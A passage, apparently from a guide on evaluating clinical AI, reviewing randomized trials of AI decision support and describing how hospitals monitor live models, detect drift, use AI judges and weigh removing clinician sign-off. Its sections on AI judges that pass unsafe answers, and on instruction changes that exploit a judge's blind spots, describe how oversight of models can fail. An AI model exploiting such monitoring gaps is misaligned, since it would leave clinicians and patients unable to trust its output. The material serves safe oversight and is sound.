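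A hospital on its own can choose an outcome that the advice affects more directly. Suppose doctors now examine 50% of these patients within half an hour, and the hospital hopes the flag will raise this to 60%. Detecting that increase would take about 380 patients per group, or four months, but would only establish that doctors came sooner.

Many tools improve the process of care but have not been shown to reduce deaths. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomized trials of AI and other decision support. Eight improved at least one process measure, and two reported fewer deaths. An intermediate outcome is most convincing when other research has already linked it to survival. For a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, one such outcome is the time from arrival to the opening of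 the artery. In the 43,234-patient trial listed in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI alerts shortened the median time for emergency patients from 96 minutes to 82.

The hospital can also accept a result that only limits how large the effect could be. If it randomizes flagged patients for one year and 12% die in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in mortality runs from 2.6 percentage points lower to 2.6 points higher. A modest benefit or harm remains possible, but a supplier's claim that the model cuts deaths by a quarter, from 12% to 9%, would be very hard to believe at this hospital. The hospital can later pool its result with those of other hospitals.

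### An alert from electrocardiograms

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomized 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 physicians. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. Patients counted as high-risk if they scored above 95% of a general reference population, and about 10% of the hospital patients did. In one group, the physician received the AI report and, for high-risk patients, a warning by text message within minutes (American Heart Association, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, 2023). In the other group, only the physician read the recording.

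Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes no effect, but two other findings support a real one. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk recordings (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), the ones with a warning, and these patients also received more intensive care.

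One secondary result is so large that it warrants caution. Among high-risk patients, 2.4% of the comparison group died of cardiac causes, compared with 0.2% of the alert group. If a tenth of the patients were at high risk, that is roughly 19 deaths compared with two, and an effect estimated from so few deaths can easily be exaggerated. Lin and colleagues also say they can't fully explain how the alert reduced deaths, and several of them may profit from the algorithm.

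*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a similar trial that found no benefit from using a model to detect hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound for 17.1% of patients with the advice and 17.3% without it, and deaths hardly differed (4.3% and 4.5%). If the advice didn't change which tests doctors ordered, there is little reason to expect that it changed survival.

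### Stroke care at 77 Chinese hospitals

The GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial randomized whole hospitals, assigning 38 to a decision support system and 39 to usual care. The system analyzed brain images, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended treatments from guidelines. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that the hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients with ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel.

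| Outcome | With the system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| The same events within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Recommended care that patients received | 91.4% | 89.8% |

The adjusted hazard ratio at three months was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). Disability, deaths from any cause and bleeding did not differ significantly.

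Randomizing hospitals instead of individual patients made the trial less precise. By a rough calculation from the number of events, this interval is about 1.6 times as wide as it would have been if every patient were independent, so the trial was about as precise as one that randomized 8,000 individual patients.

A physician who rated the trial for other doctors found it odd that disability did not change. The change may have been too small to detect. The system prevented about one event per 100 patients, so the disability rate would fall by only one percentage point even if every one of those events would have caused disability. If 15% of patients were disabled, for example, the margin of error would be about one percentage point before accounting for differences between hospitals.

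The size of the benefit is harder to explain. Patients averaged seven to eight items of recommended care each, so a rise of 1.6 points is about 12 additional items per 100 patients. Preventing one event for every 12 additional items would be a remarkably large effect. The system may have improved decisions that the quality score doesn't measure, such as choosing a drug to fit the cause of the stroke. But staff also knew which group their hospital was in, which could have influenced how they cared for patients or recorded borderline events. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) gives the number of randomized hospitals as 80, three more than the results include. NeuroNews International's *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports that the investigators also named differences between hospitals and in later outpatient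 care as limitations.

This is still strong evidence that advice can reduce a serious outcome, but it applies to the whole package. A hospital that buys only the image analysis can't expect the same result.

### The Kenyan trial of a language model

The 1,000 red alerts discussed earlier came from a trial in which Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read the record during each visit and marked possible problems green, yellow or red. The other 51 used the same record system without the advice.

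The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and physicians then judged each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

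The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled in the trial. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the advice and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points toward fewer failures with the advice.

The two results can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the advice but only 9% of those without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics illustrates the effect:

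| | Failures with advice | Failures without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Patients with the advice had a lower failure rate in each clinic but a higher one overall, because most of them attended the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for the clinic largely removes this distortion.

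The adjusted Kenyan result, which Agweyu and colleagues used as their main analysis, is more trustworthy than the crude one, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. A hospital can reduce the problem by randomizing separately within each clinic or ward, and it should specify the adjustment in the protocol before anyone sees the results.

The estimated absolute effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair if "modest" means few patients per thousand, but the interval for the odds ratio includes a 45% reduction in the odds of failure.

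They partly blame the uncertainty on fewer failures than expected, but the failure rate in the comparison group was 2%, as they had planned for. The larger problem is that they designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. With their assumed design effect of 1.5, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. For rarer events such as hospitalization and death, they cite simulations that put the number above 100,000.

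Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each when officers had the advice. The better ratings may partly reflect better writing, since officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

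Antibiotic costs were 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost four cents. But the researchers added this analysis afterward, and the four cents don't include building and supporting the software. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the advice, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering". His colleague Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so even much better clinical reasoning may change few outcomes. Patients on a hospital ward are sicker, so there is more room to improve their outcomes.

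### The earlier study in the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier study of an almost identical tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of these clinics. The clinic network described the project as quality improvement, but it also randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the software. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the records. After a first month to get used to the software, the clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those who didn't.

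Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. The two studies agree fairly well, since both found better records and neither established that patients recovered more often.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis. The reviewers also agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether a visit contained an error. Both are reasons to give more weight to the later trial, which had an independent panel and followed nearly all of its patients.

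The later trial may still have understated what the software can do. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, and the larger improvement came after managers began coaching clinicians and sending them their personal scores. The later trial added no such incentives.

Clinicians also learned from the software. The share of visits in which its first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. One clinician thought better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI." The earlier study ended on April 18, 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients in the same network four days later. Unless the trial kept officers in their earlier groups, some in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks learning from the alerts. A hospital planning a trial should therefore start with clinicians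 who haven't used the tool, and shouldn't alternate a doctor between weeks with and without advice.

Korom and colleagues found another problem with asking patients how they fared. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the clinician had given them an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than if all their drugs were appropriate (12.3%). Some may have wanted a prescription and gone elsewhere for one. Software that prevents unnecessary antibiotics could then increase return visits, so a trial that counts returns as failures should report them separately from hospitalizations and deaths.

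### Whether a hospital must randomize before wide use

Some researchers doubt that conventional trials suit AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* argues that these trials take too long and can't accommodate a model that changes. *Beyond the algorithm* also says they are often insufficient. The Kenyan trial, for example, tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and was published 13 months later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that time.

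Neither critique justifies relying on routine monitoring alone. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* separates monitoring from evidence about causes and recommends trials in ordinary care that can adapt as results come in. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomized trials in which nearly half of the tools did not improve patients' outcomes, even though they performed well technically and would have passed routine accuracy checks.

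Other researchers want randomized trials to be standard. Yuan (2024), in *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care*, considers randomized trials, tests on outside data and continual monitoring three indispensable steps toward deployment. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, calls large randomized trials medicine's gold standard and notes that most of 88 published AI trials measured intermediate results, such as finding a polyp.

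*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends a compromise called target trial emulation. Researchers write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, including who enters, when follow-up starts and what action the alert triggers. They then follow it as closely as they can using existing records. This prevents many mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for the two groups, but it can't correct for differences between the groups that nobody recorded.

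Routine evaluation is enough for some advice. If a model wrongly predicts a long stay and a discharge planner spends ten minutes on a needless application, a trial would take more effort than the mistake wasted. But advice can still be risky when a human must sign off on it. At the invented hospital, needless treatment after false flags harmed between five and 12 patients a year, depending on how well doctors judged the flags, and one hospital would never notice so few. At that rate, 1,000 hospitals using the model would harm 5,000 to 12,000 people a year, and only a large comparison could establish whether the benefit was greater. The duty to randomize falls mainly on suppliers and large health systems, which have enough patients to get an answer. A small hospital can reasonably join their trial or draw lots for the order of its own launch.

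Withholding advice can look indefensible after a patient dies. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the software. It had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. An infant in the group with access also died, after red alerts that recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts didn't display reliably at that stage. Two deaths can't establish whether the alerts save lives, so a trial needs an independent board to review the results while it is running. In the later trial, such a board met after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

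Randomization can also continue after launch, which partly answers the objection that models change. Suppose 100 hospitals like the invented one hide the flag for one in ten flagged patients whenever a new version arrives. In a year they would have 24,000 patients without the advice and 216,000 with it, enough to measure the effect on deaths to within about 0.4 percentage points. Once the hospitals have established that a version saves lives, they should show its flags for everyone.

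## Monitoring the live model and deciding whether to keep, change or withdraw it

A trial shows how a model worked during the trial. Afterward, the laboratory may buy new equipment, the supplier may release a new version, and doctors may respond to flags differently. The hospital therefore has to keep checking the model for as long as staff use it.

Little published research describes how hospitals monitor a live model and decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and included 18 studies, only some of which monitored a model in live use. They concluded that monitoring is more useful when a hospital links it to corrective action, so the protocol should state what the hospital will do about each warning sign.

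### What to check and how often

| Interval | What the hospital checks | What prompts a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Reports of possible harm | Any serious injury or death to which the advice may have contributed |
| Weekly | Missing or late inputs, failed scores, flags per ward and shift, unanswered flags | One ward's blood pressures stop reaching the model |
| Monthly | Time to examination, overrides by reason, share of flags that were correct, typical values of each input | Twice as many overrides give the reason "data wrong or out of date" |
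| Quarterly | Calibration, sensitivity, subgroups, outcomes, balancing measures, panel review of sampled flags | Of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 15% decline |

The intervals depend mainly on how fast the data accumulate. The invented hospital gets about 46 flags a week, of which nine are correct. A positive predictive value calculated from one week of flags has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. With a quarter's flags, the margin falls to about three points.

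Failed scores need a weekly check because staff may mistake a missing result for a normal one. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that 92 of 607 jobs (15%) failed in about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute. All 92 failed because the imported files lacked the type of heart image the model needed. The platform shows clinicians the reason whenever a model doesn't run.

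Clinicians in Montreal also rated the models' reports, and 78% of 638 ratings were positive. But the ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians looked more often at flagged or disputed cases. Kadoury and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement as an unbiased estimate of accuracy. For this reason, the panel should continue to review randomly chosen flags after the first year.

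Hospitals can run some checks before outcomes are known. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes software that compares a brain-bleed detector with five independent models and warns the radiologist when their results differ. The software doesn't need access to the inner workings of the supplier's product, but it can't catch a mistake that all six models make.

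### Separating ordinary variation from a signal

In three successive weeks, the invented hospital might get 38, 55 and 44 flags without anything having changed. A control chart shows how much variation to expect. The hospital plots each week's count around the average from a stable period and draws limits three standard deviations above and below it. If only chance affects a count, its standard deviation is the square root of its average:

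*upper limit = 46 + 3 × √46 = 66*

The lower limit is 26 flags a week. The hospital should look for an explanation if a week has 71 flags, but not if it has 58. When nothing has changed, a chart like this gives a false signal about once in seven years, so a hospital with 20 charts would get about three a year. Limits at two standard deviations would give more than two false signals a year on every chart, and staff would soon ignore them. Real counts also vary more than chance alone predicts, partly because of patterns such as winter infections, so the hospital should check the limits against its earlier records.

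A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each week, the hospital subtracts 46 and an allowance of 3.4 (half a standard deviation) from the number of flags, then adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It investigates when the total passes 34 (five standard deviations). If flags rise to 53 a week, the total passes 34 after about ten weeks, while the simple chart would take more than six months on average to detect the change.

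A signal from a control chart is only a reason to investigate. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a CUSUM chart used at the University Hospital of Bern to track the difference in AUROC between men and women for a model that warns of organ failure. The chart briefly crossed its warning limit and then fell back, probably because each 18-day period included few patients. Over the whole pilot, however, the AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. A chart whose starting average already included this gap would never signal it, so control charts can't replace the subgroup checks.

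Models don't always get worse over time. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a blood culture model for a year during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no signal of a change in performance on its monitoring charts. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the model's training data.

### Drift after a new laboratory test kit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, uses a model to predict which patients with chronic illness will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit, and the values began to shift gradually, probably because each patient's old result stayed in use until the next test.

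Clalit's monitoring software detected the shift by the middle of 2023. Outcomes couldn't have revealed it so soon, because the model predicts a year ahead. Noori and colleagues report a later simulation in which the shift was left uncorrected. After 18 months, the predicted risk moved by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point in about 1%.

The effect was small because LDH had little influence on the predictions. An error in a more important input could do more damage. Suppose new monitors at the invented hospital overstate breathing rates and raise predicted risks by five percentage points. The 800 patients a year whose risk was between 10% and 15% would cross the threshold. Flags would rise to about 62 a week, still below the limit of 66, but the CUSUM chart would signal after about three weeks.

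A common measure of input drift is the population stability index. The hospital divides an input's values into ranges and compares the share of patients in each range during the silent run (*p*) with the share now (*q*):

*index = sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p)*

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* treats an index of 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as severe. These cutoffs are only conventions. If the share of patients with a high lactate result doubles from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.08, which is below the cutoff for moderate drift. The hospital should also chart the share of abnormal values for its most important inputs.

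Changes in paperwork can affect a model as much as changes in equipment. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) reports that the AUROC of one model at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had fallen below 0.60 by the end of 2015, the year the hospital adopted a new set of diagnosis codes. As a simple precaution, the laboratory, the coding office and the equipment department can tell the model's owner about planned changes.

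A stable AUROC doesn't rule out drift, because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two hospitals, therefore examined calibration and alert rates as well. Good overall calibration can hide errors in small groups. Mount Sinai's model for missed appointments in New York predicted that 32% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 59% did. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures.

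Monitoring can also reveal faults the model had from the start. In Bern, Noori and colleagues found that patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours had an average predicted risk of 18% if their last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 1% if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried. A falling score could therefore reassure staff about a patient whom nobody had tested since the day before. The hospital could show the age of the last test beside the score, or show no score when the data are too old.

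### New versions and automated judges

Before the invented hospital replaces version 3.2 with 3.3, it can run both for three months and show staff only the flags from 3.2. Suppose each version flags 600 patients, 120 of them correctly, but the two versions have only 475 of these patients in common. The project team should read the records of the 250 patients whom only one version flagged. If the patients flagged only by 3.2 are mostly on the surgical wards, the hospital may want to keep that version there.

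A supplier can update a language model without changing the product's name, so the contract terms on updates should cover the underlying model too. The hospital can also keep 200 old cases and rerun them after every update. It needs to run each case several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a model that reads records to produce reports on sepsis care. Repeated answers agreed 95% of the time on average, but only 86% on whether the patient had an infection.

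Clinicians can't read every comment a language model writes, so some hospitals and suppliers use a second model to grade the first. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) calls the second model an AI judge. Judges can miss serious errors. In one evaluation of advice about children, judges passed at least 89% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. Their results also depend on how their instructions are worded. In a check of three programs that write clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

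If the judge rated 96% of the model's comments safe in May and 90% in June, the model, the judge or the patients may have changed. The hospital can find out which by repeating two tests on stored cases.

| Test | What a changed result points to |
|---|---|
| The judge grades old comments that clinicians have already rated | The judge has changed |
| The model comments on the old cases again, and clinicians rate the comments without knowing their date | The model has changed |
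| Neither result changes, but live scores still fall | The patients or their records have changed |

Old cases eventually stop resembling new ones, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of fresh cases, including some that the judge passed. They propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians and the judge disagree.

A hospital that tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one the judge scores highest may be selecting for errors the judge doesn't detect. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 25 percentage points, according to the judge's scores, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Before a new version goes live, clinicians should compare its comments with the old version's on cases that nobody used to develop it, without knowing which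 version produced which comment. The hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it return to the old version. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their detailed requirements as proposals that still need testing.

### Why a useful model can look worse

Acting on flags changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the model. The earlier estimate was that the advice prevents 18 declines a year. If the response instead prevented a quarter of the declines among flagged patients, 120 of the 480 flagged patients who would have declined would not, and the hospital would count their flags as false.

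| | Nobody acts on flags | Flags prevent a quarter of declines | Flags prevent nothing and the model has become worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Correct flags | 480 | 360 | 360 |
| Declines without a flag | 320 | 320 | 440 |
| All declines | 800 | 680 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 53% | 45% |

If the flags prevent a share *e* of the declines among flagged patients, the positive predictive value falls to (1 − *e*) times its earlier value. Sensitivity falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *se*), because the prevented declines no longer count as correct flags or in the total number of declines. If *e* is a quarter, a previously well-calibrated model seems to overstate flagged patients' risk by a third, although the model has not changed.

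The model in the middle column prevents 120 declines a year, but a hospital that watches only positive predictive value could withdraw it for the same reason it would withdraw the worthless model on the right. Unflagged patients help to tell the two models apart, because nobody treats these patients on the model's advice. If their rate of decline stays at 1.8%, the model probably still works, but if it rises to 2.5%, the model or the staff may be missing more patients.

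Retraining the model on these outcomes can undo the benefit. The new version learns that patients with a fast pulse did well, but not that they did well because a doctor came. It therefore lowers their predicted risks by about a quarter. Patients with a true risk between 15% and 20% then fall below the threshold, so 1,200 patients a year are no longer flagged. Of these, 200 would decline without treatment, and the flags had been preventing 50 of those declines. Once the flags stop, those declines return, and the next retraining restores the higher predicted risks.

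ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of this problem using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. Retraining a model after use, or building a new one where another was already in use, reduced specificity by 8% to 39%, according to HCN's *Unraveling the Unpredictable*. When models predicting death and kidney injury were introduced at the same time, each reduced the other's effectiveness by 1% to 28%. The responses to the predictions were simulated, so the losses may be larger or smaller at a real hospital.

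There are three main ways to estimate the risk patients would have had without the advice. The most reliable is to keep hiding a random share of the flags. If the invented hospital hides one in ten, 240 patients a year will have hidden flags, enough to measure the positive predictive value to within five points. But 48 of them would decline, and showing the flags would have prevented 12 of those declines. That is hard to justify once the hospital knows the advice works, unless many hospitals share the task and each hides very few flags.

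Wards or hospitals still waiting to go live can provide the same information without withholding anything extra. This works only until the last of them goes live, and their patients may differ from those elsewhere.

The hospital can also retrain the model to estimate each patient's risk both with and without treatment, and use the risk without treatment to decide whom to flag. This needs no hidden flags, but it does need untreated patients who are otherwise similar to the treated ones. Doctors tend to leave patients untreated because they look well, so the estimate of untreated risk may be too low. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) addresses the same difficulty, which it calls "confounding medical interventions". It is sensible for most hospitals not to retrain on their own live data until a statistician has checked how treatment affects it.

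### Rules for keeping, changing or withdrawing the model

| Decision | When the invented hospital makes it |
|---|---|
| Continue | The checks stay within their limits, and doctors act on warranted flags clearly more often than on unwarranted ones |
| Change the threshold | The model is still calibrated, but staff leave more than one flag in ten unanswered |
| Restrict to some wards | Results on a ward are poor for two quarters, and the team has found a cause it can't fix |
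| Pause | A data feed fails, a signal has no explanation after a week, or the advice may have contributed to a death |
| Withdraw | The team can't fix a fault within three months, the harm outweighs the benefit, or a score calculated by hand does as well |

If the model's benefit is small, a pause does little harm and the hospital can pause on weak evidence. At the earlier net benefit of 13 patients a year, a needless one-month pause would mean about one fewer patient benefits. If the flags prevent 120 declines a year, the same pause would allow ten declines. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which studies a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, warns against taking models out of use prematurely and recommends finding the cause of drift first.

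The feedback problem also affects the protocol's stopping rule, which pauses the model if fewer than 10% of a month's flags are correct. If the model's actual positive predictive value is 20%, this almost never happens by chance. If useful flags lower the apparent value to 15%, there is about a one in six chance each year that the rule pauses a model that works. The hospital should recalculate such limits after the first few months of live use.

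Decisions about single wards need similar care. Suppose 12 of one ward's 120 flags in a year are correct (10%), half the usual share. If the hospital has 20 wards of equal size and no real differences between them, there is still about a one in 20 chance that at least one ward will have a share this low. Such a result justifies reading the ward's records, which may show that the cause is a faulty monitor.

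After checking its alarm log, the hospital in Bern stopped sending alarms in the first hour after admission. Doctors had complained about alarms this early, and 16.5% of all alarms came in that hour. These alarms were about as common in patients who later went into organ failure as in those who stayed stable, and doctors were already at the bedside.

ACP Internist reports that the pattern of sepsis alerts changed at several hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, and that one of them temporarily disabled the alerts. This is the clearest documented case of taking a model out of use. Published accounts of permanent withdrawals are much harder to find, perhaps because hospitals gain little from writing them. UC Davis Health made a similar decision when it chose not to adopt the BioButton sensor, but it did so after a test rather than years of routine use.

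A hospital may also have to withdraw a model that has not failed. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* says some models can be expected to have a limited life because a better one appears or clinical practice changes. The hospital should then check what else depends on the model, such as a staffing plan or a second model that uses its score.

After a year, the hospital most likely still won't know whether patients are better off, because one hospital has too few patients to detect the expected effect. It can reasonably keep using the model if doctors reach patients sooner, the panel finds that they use the flags well, and the hospital is contributing its data to a larger comparison. If none of this is true, the 840 hours of staff time a year are a good reason to stop.

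### Whether to relax the sign-off

Once a model works, a hospital may ask whether clinicians still need to approve its output. Supporters of relaxing sign-off argue that doctors sometimes overrule a model that is more accurate than they are, and that patients die as a result. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored higher than physicians who used it.

The argument depends on three numbers. Suppose a share *p* of the advice is right, clinicians reject a share *a* of the right advice, and they catch a share *c* of the wrong advice. Sign-off increases the number of right decisions only if:

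*(1 − p) × c > p × a*

For ward flags, sign-off passes this test easily. In the earlier panel review, even the doctors who were poor at telling the flags apart rejected 40% of unwarranted flags (48 of 120) and 25% of warranted ones (20 of 80). But suppose a different model gives right advice 95% of the time, and clinicians reject 10% of its right advice and half of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, they would prevent 25 errors and cause 95. Removing sign-off would then be better, unless accepting wrong advice does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

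Opponents reply that the 95% usually comes from test cases. The kidney model described earlier did no better than chance on live data, and without a reviewer its errors would have reached patients. An unreviewed model can also repeat the same error with every similar patient until someone checks.

The best trial evidence for using fewer human checks comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomized 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9,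 and two read those that scored 10.

The main outcome in the final results, published in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than that. The result does not confirm the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%. Sensitivity improved significantly, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer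 screening*.

Based on the sensitivities, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to tell the two apart.

MASAI is strong evidence that a tested AI system can replace the second reader for most mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial offers no direct evidence about removing radiologists entirely. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, and that in principle they only have to connect the software to their existing systems. Each region should still do a silent run first.

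In January 2026 Utah went further, announcing that software from Doctronic would renew certain prescriptions without a doctor, as Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports. The pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software handles that class alone. State officials hope to reduce costs and missed doses, which is a serious argument for the pilot because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine.

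Physicians reviewed every recommendation during the first five months, so the data from that period don't test renewals without a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Without that review, about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone to a pharmacy without the information a physician wanted, and nobody knows how many of those patients would have been harmed.

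Doctronic had told regulators that its software matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company reviewed itself. That figure was a poor guide to how physicians would judge renewals, but the gap between the two figures doesn't prove a decline because they measure different tasks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot and still wanted a halt in July. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. State and federal law don't ordinarily allow software to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan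 to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warns that after a tool is accepted, its supplier may expand it with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

A review of 250 cases is too small to rule out rare, serious errors. If physicians find none, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (roughly 3 divided by 250). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A hospital that wants to relax sign-off should start with a decision it can reverse, such as a routine renewal, and randomly assign cases to review before or after the software acts. If the hospital then ends review before the software acts, clinicians should still check a random sample every month, because they can no longer use overrides to detect when the model has begun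 to drift.

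## Writing and publishing the internal review

The internal review is the hospital's own written evaluation of the model in use. The hospital uses it to record where the model helped, where it did not, and why the hospital decided to keep, change or withdraw it. A new medical director will need the review, and so will other hospitals considering buying the same product.

### The ten parts of the review

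The example below is the invented hospital's review after one year, assuming that the number of declines fell by exactly the 18 estimated earlier and that doctors examined 60% of flagged patients within half an hour instead of 50%, as the hospital had hoped.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision advised | Whether the ward doctor should examine a patient now or wait for the next round |
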